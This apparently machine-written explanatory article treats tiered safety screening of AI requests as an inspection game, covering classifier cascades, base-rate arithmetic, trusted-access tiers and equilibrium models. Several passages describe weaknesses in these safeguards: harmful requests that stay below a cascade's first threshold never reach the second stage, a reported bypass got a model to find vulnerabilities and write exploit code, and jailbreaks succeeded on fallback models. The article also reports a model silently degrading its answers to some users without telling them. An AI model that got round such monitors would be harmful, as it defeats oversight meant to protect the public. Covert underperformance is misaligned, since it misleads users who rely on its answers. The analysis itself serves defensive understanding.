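# Tiered scrutiny of AI requests as a strategic inspection problem

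## What is tiered scrutiny, and why does it become a game?

Tiered scrutiny is the practice of checking some requests, users or goods more closely than others according to estimated risk. A group that receives the same level of checking is called a tier or, at borders and airports, a lane. Tax offices do this when they audit some returns and accept the rest as filed. AI companies do it when they run cheap automatic filters on every request and slower, better ones only on the few that look dangerous. The practice is hard to analyze because some of the people under scrutiny know about the tiers and want to be placed in the lenient one.

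Airport customs channels are an example of tiered scrutiny that most air travelers have encountered. The Customs Co-operation Council (1971), now the World Customs Organization, recommended that major airports let arriving passengers choose between a red channel, for those with goods to declare, and a green channel, for those with nothing to declare. Red-channel passengers complete the customs formalities, while green-channel passengers complete none, "but the Customs may make spot-checks". Under the World Customs Organization's *Guidelines on Dual-Channel Systems in Airports*, national law should treat entering the green channel as a customs declaration, so a passenger with undeclared goods risks prosecution and the loss of the goods. Scrutiny can also be tiered within the green channel. When Hong Kong Customs (2005) publicized its own red and green channels, it told travelers that officers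 would pick green-channel passengers for baggage examination "based on risk management".

An AI company decides how closely to check each request, rather than letting the user choose. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company screens conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All traffic first goes through a probe, a classifier that uses the numbers the model computes while answering and needs very little extra compute. If an exchange looks suspicious, a stronger classifier that takes more compute examines the question and answer together and makes the final decision. A sequence like this, in which a light check covers everything and a heavier one covers only what the first flags, is called a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, traces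 the idea to 2001 work by Viola and Jones on finding objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little compute rejected the vast majority of negative examples. Some AI companies also tier by user, applying fewer blocks to people they have verified.

### Why not check everything closely?

Thorough checks cost money and block some harmless queries. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers, which had no cheap first stage, added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. They also raised the share of harmless queries that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. On a hypothetical service with ten million harmless queries a day, that would mean 38,000 more refusals a day.

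Checks also take time. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) counts safety screening among the jobs that small models do before and during a large model's reply, usually while a person or program waits. At airports, delay was the main reason for the two channels. The Customs Co-operation Council wanted to improve the flow of passengers and held that the new system would not make control less effective. Delay can also make the sorting less reliable. The World Customs Organization warns that congestion in the red channel gives passengers a reason not to choose it.

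A cascade helps reduce both running costs and wrongful refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a two-stage cascade whose first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. The cascade cost 5.4 times less to run than the single classifier they had tried before, though a newer second-stage classifier accounted for a threefold saving by itself. The first stage escalates flagged requests instead of refusing them, so it can raise many false alarms without users noticing, and a weaker, cheaper model will do.

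### Counting the errors

Any check makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless item that the check flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it passes. The catch rate is the share of harmful items that the check flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The flag rate is the share of all items that it flags. The base rate, which describes the items rather than the check, is the share of all items that are harmful.

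People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge how good a check is, and their judgment can be badly wrong as a result. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. Its check has a catch rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which most people would call excellent.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
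| Passed | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are correct, or about 8%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general rule behind the table. With *r* harmful items, *n* harmless ones, a catch rate *s* and a false-positive rate *q*, the expected number of flags is about *rs* + *nq*. Here *rs* is 90 and *nq* is about 1,000. A better catch rate would hardly help, because even a perfect one would raise *rs* only to 100. The flag rate is 0.109%, almost the same as the false-positive rate, which is always the case when harm is this rare and most flags are false alarms.

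In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) did the same calculation for a small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught every intrusion. For two thirds of alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. Axelsson doubted that any detector of the time could achieve that and still catch at least half of the intrusions. He expected that a security officer who faced mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms.

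These results depend heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows exactly. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI monitors can spot unethical behavior by a model before it happens, scores the monitors at an assumed base rate of 8%. That figure is the share of user queries that are malicious, which the paper uses as the closest available stand-in. At that rate, about 99% of the flags raised by the check in the table would be correct, with no change to the check itself.

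Whether 8% is a bad result depends on what follows a flag. If the company refuses every flagged request, it turns away eleven harmless ones for each harmful one it stops. If it sends the flagged requests to a second check, the first check has cut a million items down to 1,090, which is a very good result for a cheap filter. If the second check catches 95% of the harmful requests that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 86 harmful and 10 harmless requests remain flagged, so about nine flags in ten are right. The second check can't catch the ten harmful requests that the first one passed, because they never reach it. The company could set the first check to flag more, but that would produce more false positives. If it set the check to flag less, it could miss more harmful requests. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* shows that stricter criteria for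 a flag cut false positives quickly, but beyond a certain point they lose true targets as well.

### From sorting to a game

The arithmetic above is based on a fixed catch rate of 90%. That is fair for many sorting problems, such as weather forecasting, because the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. But if customs officers mostly stop people with large suitcases, smugglers switch to small ones, and a catch rate measured on last year's smugglers no longer holds for this year's.

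Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, used two everyday choices to distinguish decision problems from games. Whether to stay at home when rain is likely and you have no umbrella is a problem for decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. Whether to speed when the police might be patrolling is a game against a rational opponent. Tsebelis called treating the police like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy".

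Customs authorities have long known that some passengers try to avoid inspection. The World Customs Organization's guidelines recommend one-way glass between the green channel and the hall where passengers choose a channel, so that officers can spot people who seem to be waiting for a crowd to walk through with. They also suggest posting plain-clothes officers by the baggage belts. The officers are choosing where to watch passengers who are themselves choosing how to appear.

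*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes an inspection as a statistical test in which the inspector decides whether data indicate a violation. It becomes a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide what it has done. In tiered scrutiny, an adversary gains most by manipulating the risk estimate, which determines who gets a close look. The adversary also partly controls the base rate, since they may decide not to attempt a violation at all. The false-positive rate is more stable because most honest users never think about the filter.

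In game theory, the players are the parties whose choices affect one another. Here they are an inspector and an inspectee, who may or may not break the rules. With an AI service, the company is the inspector and a user who might want forbidden help is the inspectee. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, including any fines, costs and damage.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) illustrates the payoffs with ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. A passenger who buys a ticket loses the fare whether or not an inspector comes, while one who doesn't loses the fine only if an inspector comes. The operator collects any fare or fine, minus the cost of any check. If it checks everyone, everyone buys a ticket, and a large staff of inspectors brings in no fines. If it stops checking to save money, passengers have no reason to buy tickets, and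 checks become worthwhile again. In 1997, Munich's treasurer complained that the inspectors were bringing in only about half of what they cost.

No fixed plan is stable when each side's best choice keeps changing with the other's. Players can instead use a mixed strategy, choosing among actions at random with set probabilities, such as checking one passenger in twenty. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, where neither player would gain by changing only their own. In inspection games, the equilibrium is typically mixed because, as von Stengel (2014) explains in *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspector would rather not inspect someone who is obeying the rules, and the inspectee would rather obey only when an inspection is coming.

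So far, each side has chosen without knowing the other's choice. With commitment, the inspector fixes an inspection policy and announces it before the other side acts. The inspector announces the probability of a check but keeps secret who will be checked. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, credit the idea to Michael Maschler, who reasoned in the 1960s that in arms control the inspector may announce a mixed strategy but the other side may not. The other side is a state bound by a treaty, and it can hardly announce the probability that it will cheat.

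### Where inspection games came from

The theory began with nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, when the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of treaty inspection. Avenhaus describes these studies as the first serious attempts in the field. The founding paper is Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Dresher's inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line under a production limit or seismic tremors under a nuclear test ban. Ordinary sampling theory takes the population as given, but Dresher pointed out that a country that breaks the treaty may tamper with the population to make detection less likely.

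Between 1965 and 1968, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns worked for the same agency on arms negotiations in which a player does not fully know the game and has to learn about it from what the others do. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the field's history by treaty. Until 1968, researchers focused mainly on a test ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then led them to study how to account for nuclear material, and therefore measurement error and statistics. From about 1985, they studied broader agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, along with the treaty system's perceived failures in Iraq and North Korea.

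By then the mathematics had been applied well beyond weapons. Ferguson and Melolidakis retell Dresher's problem as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler, and add the example of a firm that can pay for legal disposal of its toxic waste or risk dumping it in the river. The 2002 survey by Avenhaus and his co-authors covers auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. Von Stengel's list also includes tax audits, fare evasion and homeland security, which includes airport screening.

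## How do AI companies vary scrutiny today?

An AI company can vary what it checks in a request, how strictly it treats different customers, what it does after a flag, and which conversations it reviews later. These choices affect one another. A company that knows who its customer is may block less, and one that keeps conversations for a month can still find misuse it missed at the time. In late 2026, the strictest checks concern help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

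### How Anthropic's cascade works

Anthropic has published enough about its cascade, Constitutional Classifiers++, for readers to follow a request through it. Cunningham and colleagues built the version described here to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights fixed in training and adds up the results. The total is a score that rises the more the exchange resembles harmful ones. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little work. For an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

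A single odd token could raise the score enough to block a harmless reply, so the system uses a running average of the score over recent tokens. Training the probe was harder because each training example carries one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it. If the same harmless opening appears in two exchanges and one later turns harmful, standard training would push the probe toward a 50% estimate of harm throughout that opening. The researchers therefore weighted each token *t* in proportion to exp(*z*ₜ/τ), where *z*ₜ is the averaged score at that token and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. This gives very little weight to tokens that the probe scores as harmless and heavily penalizes a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

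When the score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for the purpose. The second classifier doesn't overrule the probe. The system combines the two scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above zero. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, and the system blocks an exchange that the classifier alone would have passed. If the classifier gives −3 instead, the final score is −0.25 and the exchange goes through. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On a set of about 7,000 attempted attacks, the probe's and classifier's scores agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers did.

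Anthropic ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored conversations without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges.

The system needed about 40 times less compute than a single classifier that examines every exchange, and about 8 times less than the company's earlier two-stage cascade. The escalation rates are enough to explain the eightfold reduction. If running the second-stage classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, then on the figures given earlier, the old cascade used about 0.33 units for its first stage and 0.10 for its second, or 0.43 in all. The new system starts with a probe that needs almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so it uses about 0.055 units, an eighth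 as much. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the old cascade's compute because it ran on all traffic, even though it used less compute per exchange than the second. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI's biology monitor also has two stages, but the first only determines whether content relates to biology at all. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of this stage as a "fast, topical classifier model". Only content on this high-harm topic goes on to a second classifier, which uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for attempted misuse within the topic. Biology is easier to recognize than bad intent, so a topic filter should miss less, but it also escalates harmless content such as students' homework questions about cells. Which design uses less compute therefore depends on how much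 of a service's traffic is about biology.

Google's approach is closer to Anthropic's. The work on Gemini probes mentioned in the previous section pairs a probe with a language model prompted to act as a classifier, and tests the pair on requests for help with cyberattacks. Google used the findings when it deployed probes in Gemini. Probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, which matters for any first stage that has to cover all traffic.

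### What a cascade can't catch

Let *s*₁ be the share of harmful requests that the first stage escalates, and *s*₂ the share of those escalated requests that the second stage catches. A harmful request has to trip both stages, so the catch rate of the whole cascade is

*S* = *s*₁ × *s*₂

With *s*₁ = 0.95 and *s*₂ = 0.90, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of harmful requests. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first stage escalates 950 and passes 50. The second stage catches 855 of the 950 and misses 95. A perfect second stage would catch those 95 but none of the 50, so the cascade could catch at most 95%. A third stage could only lower the total, since it would also have to flag a request for the cascade to catch it.

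False positive rates multiply in the same way, which makes the design attractive. In the previous section's example, two checks left only about 10 false alarms among a million requests.

The formula holds only if *s*₂ describes the requests that the second stage receives. Suppose a company instead tests its two checks separately, on all harmful requests, and finds that the first catches 95% and the second 90%. If the second check misses everything the first one misses, the cascade catches 90%. If the two never miss the same request, it catches only 85%. The usual advice to combine checks with different blind spots is right when either check can raise the alarm alone, or when the company averages their scores, as Anthropic does in its second stage. It doesn't hold for escalation, because the probe alone decides which requests reach the second stage, and the system misses every harmful request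 that the probe misses.

The obvious remedy is to make the first stage escalate requests readily. In the earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal tests. A company can also escalate some requests at random, because otherwise an adversary who stays below the first threshold would never be checked by the better classifier.

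### The four cyber categories and the safety margin

A classifier also needs a definition of what to catch, which is hard to write for cybersecurity because much of the work is dual use, meaning the same skills serve attackers and defenders. Scanning code for flaws, for example, helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has dealt with this partly by releasing its strongest model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is open to general users. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and at first went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of request.

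| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better restrict access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
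| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to break into its own systems, shows why requests in the second category are hard to judge. A tester's request may be word for word the same as a criminal's, and no classifier can determine from the text who is doing the work or with whose permission. The line between the second and third categories also moves over time. If rival models become able to find a certain kind of flaw, a request to find it drops from high-risk to low-risk, even though Fable 5 hasn't changed.

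Anthropic calls the blocked fraction of low-risk requests its safety margin. The company deliberately sets the classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It accepts a higher false-positive rate in exchange for a higher catch rate. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are unusual ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. A minor jailbreak may get a request past the classifiers but yield only material within the margin, which is unlikely to do harm. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

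Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and on June 12 the US government put export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also wrongly flags ordinary coding and debugging more often. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic was judging its own failure, but the government lifted the controls after reviewing the evidence with the company.

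In biology, Anthropic began with an even wider margin and later reduced it. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone trying to make biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. They rewrote the rules that define what it targets, consulted outside experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the August update cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Users could now ask about lab results or symptoms, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Loosening the old classifier's threshold would also have let through more harmful requests, whereas a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests can reduce unnecessary blocks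 with less of that increase.

Because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, the gap between their scores shows how much the safeguards reduce performance for honest users. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's results for version 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because the cyber safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks.

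The current versions date from November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two are still one model, that Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and that organizations can apply for Mythos. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as having none of those safeguards. Anthropic wrote the four categories for Fable 5 and warned that its classifiers might change, so the exact boundaries for 5.2 may differ. Anthropic's less capable models have a smaller margin. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, only a narrow set of higher-risk requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 triggers a block or a switch to another model.

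### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a flagged request is to refuse it, but for Fable, Anthropic usually has a less capable model answer instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how this fallback works for Fable 5 and 5.1. Classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so a document the user didn't write can trigger a flag. Opus 5 answers flagged requests about biology and chemistry, and the older Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive cybersecurity. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Automatic switching is on by default for users, who can turn it off if they would rather rephrase a request, but software developers who connect to the model directly have to turn it on.

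Fallback changes the consequences of each kind of error. A nurse whose harmless question sets off the biology classifier gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none, so Anthropic can tolerate more false positives and set a wider safety margin. A would-be attacker gets only what the weaker model can provide and its own safeguards allow. The arrangement therefore relies on the fallback model being unable to do serious harm even when its safeguards fail, which isn't guaranteed. In Anthropic's own attack tests on version 5.1, paddo reports, every successful break ran on the fallback model.

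Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests. If a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, the user still pays if the subject is biology, the development of advanced language models, or distillation (using a model's output to train a copy of it). Blocks in other categories, including cybersecurity, are free at that stage. Anthropic says the charge is meant "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", and applies it only where its false-positive rates are lowest. The charge for one request is tiny, but it adds up for anyone who sends thousands.

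At launch, Fable 5 also deliberately gave weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fortune (2026) found this disclosed in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports on a model's safety. Researchers and developers objected within hours. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's apology for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and its promise that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from then on. Hiding the weakening helps against adversaries, who can't easily tell that a check has caught them. But honest users can't tell either, so they may rely on a bad answer and have no reason to report a false positive.

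### Trusted access

The checks described so far treat every user alike, and they handle the penetration tester badly because the request doesn't contain the evidence of good faith. In trusted access programs, AI companies get that evidence by verifying a person or organization, then apply fewer blocks or give them access to more capable models.

OpenAI's cybersecurity program, Daybreak, offers tiered access. Standard access needs no approval and has the ordinary safeguards. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, with the system owner's permission. The tiers cover different models, according to OpenAI's help pages.

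| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
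| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing customers only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

The newer the general model, the more trust a user needs before OpenAI relaxes its safeguards. A user with Blue approval goes back to standard safeguards when moving from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol. Individuals can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to organizations, with a few exceptions.

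Daybreak applies to an approved customer's request only if an administrator has enabled it for that user or project and it is also on for the request itself. OpenAI forbids customers to use Daybreak in products they offer to others, since anyone using such a product would get the lenient tier without being verified. OpenAI warns approved users that, even with Daybreak on, its systems may block, slow or reroute a request that looks high-risk or too ambiguous, and that the model itself may decline to help.

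Anthropic's equivalent, the *Cyber Verification Program*, had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. These tiers cover Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and newer models. Applicants fill out one form, and Anthropic places them in the highest tier they qualify for. Individuals can get only Defense Access. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organization in depth, although Glasswing members move to that tier without a new review for current models.

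Unverified users can still have Anthropic's general models review code or look for vulnerabilities in software they own. But according to the program's page, the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. Anthropic's four categories for Fable 5 class malware reverse engineering (taking malicious software apart to see how it works) as benign, but people who do it for a living still have a good reason to apply.

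Anthropic considers an applicant's customers as well as its own work. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because such organizations are more likely to pass the capabilities on. A security firm needs separate approval before it uses its access to serve clients. Those clients may receive only finished work, such as a report or patched code, and may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

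Anthropic and OpenAI run separate access programs for biology. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. SecurityBrief Asia reported that when Mythos 5 launched, Anthropic planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place. OpenAI's trusted access program for biology research requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, proof that the applicant may act for the organization, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission.

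### Fewer blocks, more identification

Verified users face fewer blocks, but they have to reveal more about themselves. An ordinary user can open an account with little more than an email address. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, an individual who wants OpenAI's trusted access goes through a government ID check, bank-style identity checks, and an assessment of signals such as device health. If the identity is genuine, these checks tie the account to a real person, who has more to lose from misuse than an anonymous user.

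A verified account is also worth more to a thief, so both companies require stronger security. OpenAI gave existing individual users until October 1, 2026 to turn on its Advanced Account Security and register a physical security key, which is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Users who later turn off the protection can lose their approval. They must then verify their identity again and reapply, and may not be approved. Anthropic has given holders of Defense Access until December 15, 2026 to adopt a login method that resists phishing and to stop using API keys, the secret codes that programs use to connect to its models. Until then, those keys expire every seven days.

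OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, whose owners had to apply again. Anthropic also reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access. Revocation gives a company a sanction that it lacks against anonymous users, who can open another account.

Logging varies more than identification does. Anthropic's cyber program requires customers to let the company retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, and by default people review the automatic safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support this human review, so the program is open there only to organizations already exempt from data retention, which can use it with none of their data stored. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control. At OpenAI, Daybreak approval doesn't change a customer's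 data settings. Even an organization that stores no data can use GPT-6 Cyber, though it must first set up a feature called Private Safety Processing and connect from a pre-approved internet address.

### What companies review later

A user might spread a harmful project over many requests, none of which looks suspicious alone, and a cascade that scores one conversation at a time has little chance of noticing. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began to retain all traffic on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days. The rule covered Fable users as well as verified Mythos users, including business customers and people who reach the models through other companies' services. SecurityBrief Asia reported that Anthropic wanted the data to detect new jailbreaks and behavior spread across several requests and to reduce false positives, and that it would not train new models on the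 data. Businesses have pushed for more privacy, and according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the September release of Fable 5.1 came with new privacy safeguards for them.

A company can review requests after the model has answered them to find harmful ones that the first stage of a cascade let through, which later stages can't catch. It can't take back the answers, but it can close the account and train its classifiers on what it found.

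These checks work only if they are switched on for everyone they are supposed to cover. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Its biological weapons classifiers had been off for contractors for 11 months, during which the contractors exchanged 133 million messages and replies with its models. Anthropic downgraded the verdict on its safeguards that it had published in February. The risk may have been low because the company had hired these contractors, but the gap put them in a tier with no biology classifier.

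## What does the basic inspection game predict?

The simplest inspection game has one tier, one inspector and one person who may break the rules. AI companies face a more complicated problem, but a few lines of algebra solve this game. The solution gives a value for the base rate, which the earlier calculations had to assume. It also implies, surprisingly, that a larger penalty may not reduce violations.

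### Solving the game

A violator gains *g* if the inspector misses the violation and loses *F* if the inspector catches it. Obeying the rules yields a payoff of 0. An inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by *c* and catches a violation with probability *b*, the catch rate. Catching a violation instead of missing it raises the inspector's payoff by *D*. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

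Suppose *g* = 1, *F* = 4, *b* = 0.8, *c* = 1 and *D* = 50. The table gives the average payoffs if a missed violation lowers the inspector's payoff by 50 and a caught one does no harm.

| | Inspectee obeys | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | Inspector −1, inspectee 0 | Inspector −11, inspectee −3 |
| Inspector doesn't inspect | Inspector 0, inspectee 0 | Inspector −50, inspectee +1 |

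As with ticket checks in Munich, no fixed plan is stable. Inspecting a violator cuts the inspector's average loss from 50 to 11, but inspecting an honest person adds a loss of 1, so the only equilibrium is mixed, with both sides randomizing.

In a mixed equilibrium, each side's probabilities make the other side's two choices equally good. Let *p* be the probability of an inspection. The chance of catching a violation is then *pb*, so a violator can expect

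*g*(1 − *pb*) − *F* × *pb* = *g* − *pb*(*g* + *F*)

If this is above zero, everyone violates, and if it is below zero, nobody does. Setting it to zero gives the inspection rate:

*p* = *g* / (*b*(*g* + *F*))

Now let *q* be the probability of a violation. An inspection has a chance *qb* of catching one, so on average it brings in *qbD* at a cost of *c*. The two are equal when

*q* = *c* / (*bD*)

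With the numbers above, *p* is 1 / (0.8 × 5) = 25% and *q* is 1 / (0.8 × 50) = 2.5%. Over 1,000 occasions there are 250 inspections and 25 violations. The inspector checks about a quarter of the violations and catches 80% of those, which is 5. These catches are worth 250, equal to the cost of the inspections. The 20 uncaught violators gain a total of 20 and the 5 caught violators lose a total of 20, so violators also break even.

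In a large population, *q* can be the share of people who violate, so nobody has to choose at random. In *Inspection and crime prevention*, Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) drop the assumption that people calculate at all. Instead, people occasionally copy others who seem to be doing better, so violations spread when violators do better than others and die out when they don't.

In this model, the violation rate *q* depends on the cost of an inspection, the catch rate and the harm at stake, but not on anything about the violator. If the cost of an inspection falls from 1 to 0.1, the violation rate falls to 0.25%, while the inspection rate stays at 25%.

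The solution also assumes that enough people are tempted to violate. If only 1% of users would ever consider it, the violation rate can't reach 2.5%. The expected benefit of a random inspection is then at most 0.01 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.4, less than the 1 unit each inspection uses, so the inspector does better not to inspect, and all of the tempted users violate. A lightweight filter that picks out a group in which 10% are tempted makes inspection worthwhile within that group, which is one argument for tiers.

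### The smallest penalty that can deter

An inspection rate can't exceed 100%. The equilibrium above therefore exists only if *g* is no larger than *b*(*g* + *F*), which rearranges to

*F* ≥ *g*(1 − *b*) / *b*

Kolokoltsov and colleagues include the same condition in their game. If the penalty is smaller than the condition requires, a violator gains from the violation even when the inspector checks every time.

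| Catch rate *b* | Smallest penalty that can deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

Avenhaus states the condition in terms of the chance of escaping detection. In the notation used here, a state keeps to an arms control treaty if that chance is below *F* / (*g* + *F*). This is the deterrence threshold, the lowest chance of success at which an adversary still attempts a violation. The threshold is 80% when *F* = 4 and falls to zero when *F* = 0, where any chance of escaping detection makes a violation worth attempting.

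If getting caught carries no penalty, constant inspection can't deter anyone unless it is perfect. A check that catches 99% of violations still leaves a violator with an average gain of 0.01 × *g*, which is more than the zero gain from obeying. An anonymous user of an AI service faces almost no penalty, because they can open another account. Even without deterring anyone, the check still stops 99% of attempts, which may be all the company needs.

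Small costs can change this. If every attempt costs *k*, whether or not it succeeds, the average payoff under constant inspection with no penalty is (1 − *b*)*g* − *k*. With a 99% catch rate, a cost of just over 1% of the prize is then enough to deter. Charges for blocked requests and identity checks on new accounts both raise *k*. Whether they raise it enough depends on how much the adversary values success, which may be a great deal for a weapon.

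### The penalty paradox

If the authorities raise the penalty from 4 to 9, the equilibrium inspection rate falls to 1 / (0.8 × 10) = 12.5%, and the violation rate stays at 2.5%.

At the old inspection rate of 25%, a violator would now lose 1 on average, so people stop violating. Inspections then find nothing, so the inspector cuts back until the rate reaches 12.5%, where violating is worth the risk again. Over 1,000 occasions there are still 25 violations, but the inspector catches only 2.5 of them on average instead of 5, so slightly more succeed. The inspector saves 125 on inspections and loses 125 through missed violations. The harsher penalty has made neither side better or worse off.

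Tsebelis concluded that in a game with only a mixed equilibrium, changing one player's payoffs changes the other player's behavior. This contradicts Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime, in which a criminal weighs the gain against the penalty times the chance of detection, so a larger penalty reduces crime. Becker treats the chance of detection as fixed, but in the inspection game it depends on the inspector's incentives.

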